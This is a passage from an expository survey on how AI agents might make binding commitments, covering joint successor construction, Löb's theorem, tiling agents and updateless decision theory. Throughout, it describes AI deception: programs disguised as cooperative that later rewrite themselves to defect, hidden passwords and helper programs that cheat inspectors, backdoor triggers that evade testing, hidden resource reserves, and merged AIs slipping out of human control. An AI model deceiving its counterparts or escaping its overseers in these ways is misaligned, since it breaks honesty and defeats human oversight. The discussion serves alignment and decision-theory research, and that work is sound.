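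B also has to check that the rule recommends keeping *this* promise. FDT takes the agent's beliefs as inputs, including its beliefs about B. If A thinks that B's reading was right only 60 per cent of the time, or learns during the interval that B looked only at the file's name, the rule may recommend breaking a promise that it would otherwise recommend keeping. If B obtained the promise by a threat, an FDT agent may refuse to honour it for the same reason that it refuses blackmail.

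Both checks have to succeed, so B's doubts accumulate. With the original payoffs, B should accept the deal only if the chance that A will defect is at most one half. Suppose A will defect unless it has the stable rule and the rule favours keeping the promise. If B is 80 per cent sure that A has the rule, and 80 per cent sure that the rule, if A has it, favours keeping the promise, the chance that A will keep the promise is 64 per cent, and B should accept. If B is only 70 per cent sure of each, the chance falls to 49 per cent, and B should refuse.

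## The view that both parties should build the successor together

To trust a reflectively stable agent without a lock, B has to find the stable rule in A's existing program and be sure that A really runs that program. Joint construction avoids both tasks. A and B agree on a design for a new agent, build it while monitoring each other, transfer their resources to it and shut down. B doesn't need to learn what A was running, because A's old program no longer controls anything.

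### From trading to merging

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about decision theory, first raised the idea on a mailing list. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows something the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because the managers and employees of a large company pursue their own aims.

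Two AI systems could merge by creating a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it all their information and property. Each would have to check only during construction that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thought this would be much easier than verifying what an existing AI is running.

In 2009 Dai connected the idea with source code. Tim Freeman, another contributor to the list, had proposed that A could prove its code to B by rebuilding itself from scratch while B watches, after which the new version takes over A's resources. Dai pointed out that if B also gives its resources to the new machine and shuts down, the same technique merges the two agents. The machine can run any program they have agreed on.

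If both parties watch the successor being built, it is less likely to have hidden parts. An existing agent may have a scheduler or a second process that it didn't disclose, but a new machine contains only what the parties put into it. They can also choose a program that both can analyse, instead of having to inspect A's program as it is. Neither side has to prove that it is rational, as a defender of merging noted in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, a 2017 forum post that treats cooperation and self-modification as one problem.

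### The construction-service game

A commenter wanted something more exact: a tournament that one could program in Python, with two small programs that carry out a merger. Dai answered with a game in four steps:

1. Each player submits a text to a construction service.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct text, with the text as its program. Two identical texts produce a single machine.
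3. Each player may transfer its resources to the machine built from its text, which then makes that player's moves.
4. The machines, and any players who kept their resources, play the underlying game.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Dai proposed that both players submit the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has done this and defects otherwise. Suppose B does its part. With the payoffs used so far, A has these options:

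| What A does | What happens | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Submits the common program and transfers | One machine makes both moves and cooperates | 2 |
| Submits the common program and withholds | The machine defects for B, and A moves for itself | 1 at most |
| Submits another program and transfers to its machine | B's machine defects against A's machine | 1 at most |
| Submits another program and withholds | B's machine defects, and A moves for itself | 1 at most |

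Each party does best by keeping to the plan if the other does, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium. If A withholds its resources, the machine detects this, because it moves only after the transfers are complete, and defects on B's behalf. A then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, so even its better option leaves it 1 worse off than keeping to the plan. The similar swap in the four-step game gained A 1 because A defected after B's program had settled on cooperating.

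There is also an equilibrium in which both players keep their resources and defect, since neither can get more than 1 against a defector. But once both have submitted the common program, transferring is never worse for A than withholding. If A transfers, it gets 2 if B transfers too and 1 if B withholds and defects. If A withholds, it gets at most 1 in either case.

Dai conjectured that agents can achieve the same cooperation by inspecting each other's code as by building a successor together. Agents that knew each other's code would probably adopt a common decision procedure, and two machines running the same procedure are in effect one machine in two places. Other contributors helped work out that either method can reach the same range of outcomes as the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues.

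The two rivals discussed earlier averaged 5 each by letting a shared coin flip decide who gives way. The joint machine makes such lotteries easier because it can toss the coin itself. If the rivals instead produce the flip from numbers in their programs, they have to submit the programs at the same moment, because whoever submits second could choose a winning number.

### Making the first transfer safe

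Outside the game, one party will probably have to transfer its resources first, and a commenter objected that the other could then back out. Dai's solution was to program the machine so that if only one party transfers, the machine acts exactly as that party would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only when it holds both parties' resources.

Suppose A transfers its resources to the machine on Monday and B is due to follow on Tuesday. If B backs out and defects, the machine also defects, as A would have, so A gets 1, the same as if it had kept its resources. If B follows, both get 2. A can therefore go first without risk, and B has nothing to gain by backing out.

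A drawback of the safeguard is that the machine must contain A's own way of acting as well as the agreed plan. This is just the word "defect" in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a long conflict it might be most of A's program, which B would then see during construction. The parties also need a definite test of whether a transfer has taken place, and the test must settle what the machine should do if B hands over only nine-tenths of its resources.

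Another suggestion was to transfer resources visibly and in small instalments. The commenter who had raised the objection replied that a procedure able to protect every instalment would also protect a single transfer, and that any weaker procedure would leave at least one instalment open to theft. Some resources, such as privileges and obligations towards third parties, can't be divided.

### Staying separate

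A and B could instead each rebuild itself while the other watches, and remain two agents. The same commenter thought this was equivalent to merging. The new A would differ from the old one only in having a protocol for binding agreements, which would take effect once B had also rebuilt itself.

Two separate agents have to agree on whether the deal is in force, and a party can gain by making them disagree. Suppose A and B each send a trustworthy program that cooperates once it has confirmed that the other runs the same code. A arranges for the last confirmation to reach B's program but not its own. B's program then cooperates, while A's defects because it wrongly classifies B's program as a cheat. A gets 3 and B gets 0, although neither program has broken a rule.

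Asking each other what they believe would not fully reassure the programs, even though neither can lie, because A could cut the line just after the reassuring answer went out. Every further confirmation creates another last message for A to block. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two armies that must attack together cannot be certain they agree on the plan if they communicate by messengers the enemy might capture, because whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived.

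Dai proposed a protocol that makes cheating unlikely instead of impossible. It assumes a secure channel that either owner can block at any time, but where neither can read, insert, delete or reorder messages.

1. One program sends a random bit, 0 or 1.
2. Each program answers every bit it receives with another bit. It chooses at random, except that the number of 1s it has sent may never exceed the number it has received by more than one.
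3. A program that receives N 1s before a time limit treats the other as a cooperator. Otherwise it treats the other as a defector.

The programs' counts of received 1s never differ by more than one. Cutting the line therefore helps A only in the short period when B's program has received its Nth 1 and A's program has not. If A cuts the line earlier, both programs defect and A gets 1 instead of 2. If A cuts it later, both cooperate anyway.

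With a fixed number of confirmations, A could count the messages and block the last one. Random bits prevent this because A can see the messages but not which ones are 1s. The position of the Nth 1 varies between exchanges, and the spread of likely positions grows roughly with the square root of N. The period in which blocking messages would benefit A stays about as short as before, so A's best chance of acting within it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Making N a hundred times larger reduces that chance to about a tenth.

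The protocol also requires that A be unable to read its own program, since A could otherwise read the counts and cut the line at the right moment. The program would have to run on hardware that hides its contents from its owner, which is the kind of lock discussed earlier. Dai offered the protocol as a proof of concept and thought merging into a single machine had the advantage, because two separate machines could reach different conclusions about whether the deal is in effect.

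Separate successors can also be locked into demands that clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. If each does so before learning that the other has, the demands add up to 120 per cent and neither successor can back down. Parties building a joint successor have to agree on one division before it exists.

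### What the parties keep back

If A and B build the successor together, B has to judge whether A has handed over everything, instead of what A's program will do. A could keep a hidden server, a bank account, or a copy of itself that knows the passwords. Suppose such a reserve would let A take 3 and leave B with 0. B should then merge only if it thinks the chance of a reserve is one half or less, the same limit as in the four-step game.

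A participant in a 2019 online discussion thought this kind of cheating might be easier for AI systems than for people, because people have bodies and so can't easily hide from punishment, while a program could copy itself anywhere and go back on its word. Still, a small hidden reserve may not help much. If A and B each own 100 units and A hides 5, the joint machine has 195 to defend itself with.

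Both agents are supposed to shut down at once in the final step, but the timing probably matters less than a critic supposed in the discussion of *Self-modification as a game theory problem*. The critic saw this step as a chance to defect. If A has transferred everything, it can do little harm by running a minute longer, and if A has kept a reserve, shutting down the visible A exactly on time won't protect B.

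The critic also remarked that almost every business deal had involved some cheating, each time of a new kind. The defender of merging answered that the parties can design the process so that any deviation helps the other side, and that advanced AI systems would devise a secure method themselves. On the first point, Dai's safeguard helps the other side when a party openly withholds, but it does nothing about a reserve that the machine can't detect. The second point is a prediction, and the critic countered that an AI able to prove its good faith could also fake the proof.

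The building site also has to be trustworthy. If A supplied the chips or owns the workshop, it may be able to alter the machine later, as the charity could with a server in its own basement. In 2008, Dai noticed a related difficulty with minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal. A trusted third party could verify the rewriting, and groups could combine this way until only two were left, but those two would have no third party.

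Agents that are far apart cannot both watch the successor being built. B could send a representative, but would need to know that the representative's code arrived unchanged, which is the problem joint construction was supposed to solve. When a commenter objected that the procedure might require a lot of resources, or be impossible across large distances, Dai agreed and said that the proposal assumed the necessary technology.

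### Secrets and bargaining power

Merging can enforce a bargain, but the parties still have to reach one. Dai described the aim as eliminating courts, not bargaining.

An example from the 2019 discussion illustrates the value of enforcement. In a war, country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. Both would do better to roll a ten-sided die that gives A the victory nine times in ten. Without enforcement, A can still go to war if it loses the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered to 0.99. A jointly built machine holding both countries' resources could enforce the result.

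The countries would first have to agree that the figure is 0.9. If A has a secret weapon, it will want a larger share, but revealing the weapon would let B prepare for it. To avoid this, the defender of merging in the 2017 discussion proposed that B build, under A's watch, a successor that will give A more if a check confirms the advantage.

Critics replied that B could make the promise visible only by disclosing the successor's code, which would reveal B's own secrets. B also learns something from the mere claim of a hidden advantage, and the advantage might itself be a way to cheat on such promises. One critic concluded that the parties would need a neutral machine in control of all the relevant resources before they could start to bargain, which would already amount to a merger.

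Another commenter recalled the political scientist James Fearon's argument that there are essentially two reasons rational states go to war instead of settling: private information and the inability to commit. Joint construction addresses the inability to commit. For private information, the commenter suggested modelling a game in which one side privately knows its cost of war, then adding a move that lets both sides agree to reveal information before they bargain. Nobody in the discussion solved such a game.

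Each side also has a reason to look strong, because its bargaining power determines how much weight its goals receive. The defender would rather merge with a paperclip maker, and spend X/2 on paperclips, than fight a war that destroys X. The critic thought this would encourage the paperclip maker to arm itself. According to the defender, the parties would account for the cost of a possible arms race while bargaining, without actually having one. They would need good estimates of what the other could build, and the defender conceded that such bargaining would probably involve "all sorts of deception".

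### Agents that cannot or will not merge

Joint construction suits agents that care about results and not about who achieves them. A paperclip maker may accept being shut down if its successor makes more paperclips. An agent that values its own survival, or wants to make the paperclips itself, loses something it values when the successor replaces it. People cannot merge into a joint successor.

An AI's values may not be in a form that anyone can average. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) doubts that an explicit utility function will fully describe them, and asks whether uncertainty about an AI's real code and data would cripple negotiations. In the 2019 discussion, Dai had answered a similar doubt about goals buried in a neural network. He said the agents would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their goals, and could then build a successor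 that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete any whose goals were too entangled to isolate. This assumes that making goals separable would not much reduce an AI's ability.

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, the post that began this discussion, considers what would follow if AIs could merge easily. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that people could live safely among far more capable robots if both obeyed the same laws, much as retirees rely on the law of the country they move to. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions to keep people safe would probably be futile.

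Dai also saw a conflict between merging and human control. Suppose A's owner can shut A down or change how it works, and B has no such owner. If the owner can still change the joint machine, B's share depends on someone who never joined the agreement. If not, the owner loses control of everything A transferred. So an AI that people can correct may not be able to merge with one that is outside human control.

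A follow-up, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, describes another way to coordinate easily. Copies of one AI that all serve the same person could take over large parts of an economy without having explicit utility functions. They would have little need to make commitments to one another, because they serve the same interests, but they would still need a way to make them to outsiders.

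### Choosing the successor's goal

Even agents willing to merge may reject the most obvious merger. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs. One gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 unit if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. A machine that adds the two utility functions together will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed. If the chances are 80 per cent for paperclips and 75 per cent for staples, it will make paperclips, so the staple maker will refuse to merge.

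A fair coin toss would give the two AIs chances of 40 and 37.5 per cent, which both might accept. But a machine that maximises the sum never rates a coin toss above the better of its two outcomes, so it has no reason to toss the coin. A later proposal was to toss the coin first and then build a machine with the winning goal.

Differences in belief cause similar trouble. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each. Trying a combination costs $1, which would otherwise be worth 2 units. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 units from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance, so it would expect only 1.35 units from trying one and would leave the safe closed. Both AIs would foresee this and stay separate.

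Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a shared machine must act if its policy can't be changed to help one player without hurting the other. The machine must judge each player's interests by that player's own beliefs, and over time give more priority to the player whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

This rule can lead the machine to exploit one of its builders. Suppose it controls both moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma and starts with equal priorities of 0.5 for A and B. It values mutual cooperation at 2 and having one side exploit the other at 1.5. Before it moves, it observes an event that A had thought 80 per cent likely and B 20 per cent. The priorities become 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Having A defect while B cooperates is now worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and mutual cooperation is still worth 2, so the machine has A defect and B gets 0.

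B had reason to accept these terms because it thought the event unlikely, and if the event had not occurred, the machine would have exploited A instead. Each builder expected 2.4 from the arrangement, compared with 2 from certain cooperation. Dai suspected that agents following updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT, would not need to shift priorities in this way, but had not worked this out.

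### The successor's freedom to change itself

The joint machine may be able to rewrite itself, and A and B will no longer be there to watch. But it has less reason to cheat than they had. As long as it gives A's and B's goals equal weight, a rewrite that makes one side defect lowers the outcome's value from 2 to 1.5. By the argument for goal stability, a machine that judges changes by its current goals will avoid such a rewrite.

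That protection covers only what the builders wrote into the machine's goal. Suppose the paperclip and staple makers build a machine whose goal is to maximize the sum of their two functions, and give it a separate instruction to toss the coin a year later. Tossing the coin then has an expected value of 0.775 units, while making paperclips yields 0.8. The machine achieves more of its goal by deleting the instruction and making paperclips, so the staple maker, which shut down a year earlier, gets nothing.

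## Whether an inspection can cover every later rewriting

The staple maker helped write the joint machine's program and knew every line, but the machine still deleted the coin toss a year later. To avoid this, an inspector has to work out from today's code what every later version will do.

A sceptic argued in a 2022 online essay that people cannot verify that a powerful AI system will keep a commitment through every later rewriting. In the example, people hold a paperclip maker in a box and offer to release it if it will leave them half the universe. Once free, it would make half as many paperclips if it kept its word. The people therefore have to predict what a far more capable descendant of the machine will decide in the distant future. If they put the odds that it will keep its word at about even and release it on that basis, they would release a dishonest machine just as readily as an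 honest one, so the machine gains nothing by being honest.

The same reasoning applies to A and B. Let h be the chance that B accepts a program that will keep its promise, and t the chance that B accepts one that looks honest but will break it. With the payoffs used so far, an honest program expects 2h + (1 − h), or 1 + h, and a disguised one expects 3t + (1 − t), or 1 + 2t. Honesty pays only if h is more than twice t. If B accepts 90 per cent of honest programs, it has to catch more than 55 per cent of the disguised ones. (The earlier limit of 2/3 for an FDT agent is the case in which B makes both kinds of mistake equally often.)

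The sceptic gives reasons to expect t to be high. A commitment that B finds in the code may not govern the whole program, because a part that B did not understand could overwrite it later. An agent also gains more by seeming readable than by being readable, since a successful disguise earns 3 instead of 2. It could also cheat some readers and deal honestly with others. Suppose an obscure passage in A's program hides a password, and the program cooperates only with parties who find it. A skilled reader finds the password and gets cooperation. A less skilled reader sees a mostly sensible program with a few passages they can't follow, accepts it and is cheated.

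The essay adds that such bargains are pointless, because anyone able to verify one could build an AI system that would help them without a bargain. That is a fair point about people still choosing what to build, but it doesn't apply to two agents that already exist and each own things the other wants, since neither can replace the other with a friendlier one.

B can also protect itself by refusing any program it can't read completely. This test will reject some honest programs, but it should reject more of the disguised ones. If h falls from 90 to 60 per cent while t falls from 50 to 10 per cent, honesty goes from slightly worse for A than cheating to clearly better. The sceptic accepts that a machine facing such an inspector would have a reason to make itself simple, but doubts that people could ever understand a mind that well. Two programs of similar ability have a better chance of understanding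 each other, particularly if A writes a short new program for the deal.

B may read all of the code and still not know what a later version will decide. B doesn't need to know this if each version must pass the right property on to the next.

### A property that every replacement inherits

B wants A's program to keep the promise if it is the version that acts, and to install only replacements that meet the same description. This description refers to itself, so it needs a more careful definition. Let S be the largest set of programs such that every program in S keeps the promise if it acts, and every replacement it would install is also in S. If the disclosed code is in S, so is every later replacement. Whichever version acts will therefore keep the promise, even though B has read only the first.

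Suppose A could run any of five programs:

| Program | Its own move | Replacements it would install |
|---|---|---|
| P | Cooperate | P, Q |
| Q | Cooperate | P |
| R | Cooperate | P, V |
| U | Cooperate | Q, R |
| V | Defect | None |

B can find S by elimination. It first removes V, which defects, then R, which might install V, and then U, which might install R. P and Q remain because neither can install any program other than P or Q. An inspector who checked only each program's own move would accept every program except V. One who also checked the moves of the immediate replacements would reject R but still accept U, which is two rewritings away from defecting.

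P's clause might read "install a new version only if it is P or Q". Suppose the deal falls due at noon, and P can also start other programs to do chores. At eleven it starts a helper and gives it the password for submitting A's move, and the helper defects. P has kept to its clause because it has installed no new version. B never checked the helper, since it did not count as a replacement.

B could widen the clause to cover every program that P starts, pays or gives a password to. The clause would then extend to P's compiler, its cloud provider and anybody it hires, and P could prove very little about most of them. B could instead require that only programs in S can submit A's move. That would probably mean tying the password to those programs with attestation, so the clause would again depend on an outside lock.

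Better drafting is unlikely to solve this completely. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. There is no natural line between P and its tools, so B's definition has to draw one, and A can put the part that defects on the tools' side.

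The elimination was easy because there were only five programs and the table listed what each would install. But by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends this to self-modification, arguing that no general method can decide whether a program will preserve a property as it rewrites itself. On its account, certifying each version in turn never establishes that the property will last. B cannot solve the problem by appointing another AI system as a permanent supervisor either, because a much weaker supervisor sees only part of the audited system's behaviour, and an equally powerful one needs a supervisor of its own.

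These results rule out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but P doesn't need one. It can reject any replacement it is unsure about, though this means rejecting some good ones. The certificates together cover every later version if each one covers both the program's conduct and its rule for replacing itself, as membership of S does. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* makes a similar proposal for software that can inspect and change itself. If every change must come with a proof, it is possible to prove things about the whole system even as its parts change. Amin thinks progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

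### What a proof of cooperation covers

Game theorists already have programs that search for proofs about one another. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to replace the copy-matching program with something less brittle. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, using Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. FairBot's search has no limit, so it is a mathematical idealization. Duclaux and colleagues work with a version that always finishes, called DupocBot, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". Given an opponent π, DupocBot(k) looks through all proofs of at most k symbols for a proof that

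run(π‖DupocBot(k)) = C,

which says that π cooperates when it receives DupocBot(k) as input. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

When two copies of such a program meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. One would expect both to give up and defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists all got the answer wrong at first.

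The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that a system can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only if it can already prove X. For example, suppose X is the statement "V never defects", which is false for the V in the table. If PA could prove "if PA proves that V never defects, then V never defects", it would also prove that V never defects, which is false. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove that its own proofs of a statement would be reliable, unless it can already prove that statement.

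This limitation helps FairBot. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate", and write □X for "PA proves X". If a proof of X exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, because they are programmed to do so. PA can verify this from their code, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, and both programs cooperate.

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or, within limits, search for proofs in different formal systems. They also cooperate with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would safely earn them 3. To avoid this waste, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test, but PA cannot prove that it does. FairBot would cooperate with a constant defector only if it found a proof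 of something false, so proving that it won't requires proving that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do. PrudentBot therefore runs the extra test in PA+1, a stronger system that adds the consistency of PA as an axiom.

Duclaux and colleagues have checked their results on such programs in the proof language Lean, so the mathematics is secure. It is less clear how large k has to be in practice. *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem and notes that a good bound would turn a theorem about what is possible into an estimate of the resources required.

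These proofs cover only the text π that DupocBot received, not code that A installs later. Raising k only allows longer proofs about the same text. DupocBot could require a proof of the stronger claim that π belongs to S, but π would then have to evaluate its own replacements, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that.

### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose A₀ acts only if a formal system T proves the act safe, which here means that it breaks no promise to B. A₀ would like to hand over to A₁, which is faster but has the same rule and also uses T. Its reasoning runs as follows:

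1. From A₁'s code, A₀ can prove that A₁ will perform an act only if T proves the act safe.
2. Before handing over, A₀ has to prove that whatever A₁ does will in fact be safe.
3. The missing link is the statement "if T proves an act safe, then it is safe".
4. A₀ reasons in T, so T would have to prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for acts that it can already prove safe.

A₀ therefore can't proceed unless it can prove, for each act open to A₁, either that the act is safe or that A₁ won't perform it. That largely defeats the purpose of having a successor, which is to find good plans that A₀ hasn't thought of. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. An agent that obeys its clause strictly will keep its promise to B but will hardly ever be able to improve itself.

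The simplest repair is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₁ consist of T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and let T₃ add it about T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because Löb's theorem restricts only what a system can prove about itself. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The agent that uses T₀ can still act, but it has no weaker system to give a successor. Each generation can also prove less than the one before, even though self-modification is meant to improve the agent.

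This may be acceptable for a single deal. If A rewrites itself once an hour and the deal is due in two days, 48 levels are enough. The repair fails if the agent expects to keep improving without limit or the promise has no end date.

The obstacle limits A₀ because T can't prove its own soundness, but B can reason in a stronger system that assumes T is sound. B can then prove that any successor A₀ approves belongs to S, as do all later successors. That proof is of little practical use as long as A₀ can't approve any successor. Most proposed repairs therefore try to give the agent some other reason to trust its successors.

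### Ways around the obstacle and what they cost

One reader of a summary of the 2013 paper asked why the agent couldn't require every successor to contain the same restrictions. The agent would then compare texts instead of proving that its successor's proofs are sound. Suppose a small core checks every act and only the core can submit moves, while the rest of the program proposes acts and may change freely. A₀ accepts any successor with an identical core. B can use its stronger system to prove, once for all such successors, that the core keeps the promise.

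The reader also saw a drawback: the agent can never improve its basic logic. Any error in the core stays there. This hardly matters for a two-day deal, and B would probably prefer a core that nobody can improve. But it would seriously restrict a system that has to correct its own standards of proof over many years. The core also shares the weakness of P's clause, since it controls only the acts that pass through it.

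#### Trusting a successor without predicting it

*Vingean Reflection*, a technical report by Fallenstein and Soares, deals with how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New report* (2015), presents this as one part of keeping a self-improving system aligned with human interests. Such reasoning is difficult because an agent that could predict exactly what a smarter successor would do would already be as smart as the successor.

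People sometimes trust a machine on more abstract grounds. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively. In work on tiling agents, the corresponding rule is that an agent should prove that *every* act its successor performs will be safe, without naming the acts.

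B's requirement has the same form, because S covers all replacements without listing them. But this form only specifies what kind of statement the agent should prove. If the agent has to prove formally that its successor reasons soundly, it still faces the Löbian obstacle. A also has a reason to make B think that its program is honest, whereas Deep Blue had no reason to mislead its programmers about whether it was trying to win.

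#### Probability instead of proof

An agent could instead settle for a high probability that its successor is sound. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would be in.

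Their first theorem concerns a version called UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that two policies have the same expected value if they lead to the same outward behaviour once all their self-modifications have taken effect. Any policy that involves rewriting has an equivalent that behaves the same way without rewriting. The two have the same expected value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

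Unlike the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, this one allows for other parties who predict the agent. But it assumes that B's inspection already works. Suppose one program defects openly, while another looks cooperative but turns itself into a defector after B has read it. The theorem assumes that they earn the same because they behave the same in the game. If the disguised program fools B, it gets 3 while the open defector gets 1, so the assumption fails and the agent has a reason to rewrite itself. B therefore can't rely on the theorem unless B can see through the disguise.

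Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied with the theorem because an agent that settles all its responses in advance never has to trust a later self. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, which works out each response separately. A UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button, forgets its choice and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self is more than 2/3 likely to choose red, it chooses red too, and may end up with $5 instead of $10. An agent at risk of this has a reason to turn itself into one that plans all its responses at once.

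Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if several assumptions hold, including some that exclude coordination failures of this kind. The agent must know that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what those choices will be. It must also know how good its best later choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response to one observation and cannot force further modifications. This excludes the case B is worried about, in which A replaces its whole program. They expect that this limit can be relaxed, but not removed entirely for agents that learn, because such an agent can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

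*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up, relaxes the requirement that the agent know the value of its later choices exactly. If the agent's estimate can be wrong by up to ε, it prefers a self-modification over staying unchanged by at most ε. Under further assumptions, a learning agent's average error goes to zero over time.

A low average error rate gives B limited assurance, because B's deal could be one of the mistakes. An agent that goes wrong in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in the first million. Its error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and keeps falling, but the mistakes never stop. To guarantee the best overall result without assumptions about how its choices interact, the agent must also keep trying every combination of actions, though more and more rarely. This could lead it to break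 a promise occasionally.

The follow-up still covers only changes to a single response and does not settle the case of a successor that reasons separately. One idea for that case is to let the predecessor and successor communicate. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) describe work on a theorem based on this idea. The work began with a proof sketch that turned out to be wrong.

#### Trust for a limited time

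*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification in self-improving language models with approximate trust in a successor over a fixed period. This suits B, since most deals have a deadline, but uncertainty grows with each replacement. If each replacement has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the promise, the chance that the promise survives falls below one half at the 69th replacement. B should then refuse a deal that allows 69 or more rewritings, a number reached in less than three days at one rewriting an hour.

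### Whether cooperation and self-modification are the same problem

A₀'s difficulty with its successor resembles B's difficulty with A. *Self-modification as a game theory problem* claimed in 2017 that they are the same problem. An agent that cooperates with another agent or builds a successor has to be sure that the other agent's actions will serve its own goals, but it cannot fully understand an agent as complex as itself. If the claim is right, a good theory of cooperation would also be a theory of stable self-modification, and neither could be much easier to find than the other. The post suggested that the reasoning behind FairBot might help remove the Löbian obstacle.

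Work on tiling supports part of this. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes tiling as a case of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. *Understanding Trust* defines trust so that it can hold between two agents and between earlier and later versions of the same agent.

But Löb's theorem helps FairBots and hinders successors, for reasons that count against the stronger claim. When two FairBots find a proof that both will cooperate, they cooperate because of it, so the principle "if provable, then true" holds because of how they work. A proof that an act is safe, by contrast, does not make it safe. A₀ also needs the principle for every act A₁ might consider, including unsafe ones, whereas the FairBots need it for only one statement. FairBot's solution therefore can't simply be carried over to successors.

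A builder also knows much more about its successor than B knows about A. As one commenter on the 2017 post observed, a stranger can send false source code, but an agent that writes its successor's code knows what it wrote. Another noted that a software agent can build its successor inside a virtual machine and examine all its workings. It could even start the successor with no memories of anything outside the simulation, which would make deception harder. (A third objected that people create children with only a hazy idea of what the children will want, and that a successor becomes a separate agent once it has had experiences its builder did not observe.)

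B has none of these advantages. It has to establish first that A is running the disclosed code, and then that the code will pass the promise on. If the problem of self-modification were solved, B still would not know which program A is running. The solution might not even protect the promise, because A can have every reason to trust a successor that will cheat B. The paperclip maker, for example, got the successor it wanted by deleting its promise of wire.

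### When the code is a large neural network

So far B has been dealing with programs that somebody can prove something about. Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will keep a promise in all circumstances, let alone that it will build only successors that do. The sceptic worried about a few parts of a program being hard to understand, but nearly all of a large network is. *Math for AI safety* notes that even the engineers who design such systems often can't understand how they think, except by reading the text the systems produce while reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without producing any.

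A hash of the weights would show B whether the network has changed, but not what it will do. An unchanged network can still write a helper program and give it a password. B could run tests, but even a very large number may miss a rare trigger. For example, a network might defect only when it sees one particular sequence of 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible sequences, so a million random tests have roughly one chance in a million of including the trigger.

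B may also be able to cooperate with only partial information. Duclaux and colleagues extend the program game to cases where a program receives only a probability for each program its opponent might be. Their example is a deployed model that others can question without seeing its weights. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. But these results also rest on the assumption that the submitted program is the one that acts.

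For a simple promise, B may not need to understand the network. The network could propose A's moves while a short ordinary program holds the only password for submitting them. That program would cooperate with B at noon whatever the network proposed, and would accept no new version of itself before then. B could read the program, prove that it belongs to S, and ignore any changes to the network, as long as the network can't alter the program or get the password. The same arrangement would work for a fixed payment or a promise not to spend certain funds. It would not work for a promise never to help B's competitors, because no short program could recognize every way of breaking that promise, so B would have to judge the network and everything it might build.

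## What a commitment is worth when someone else can retrain the agent

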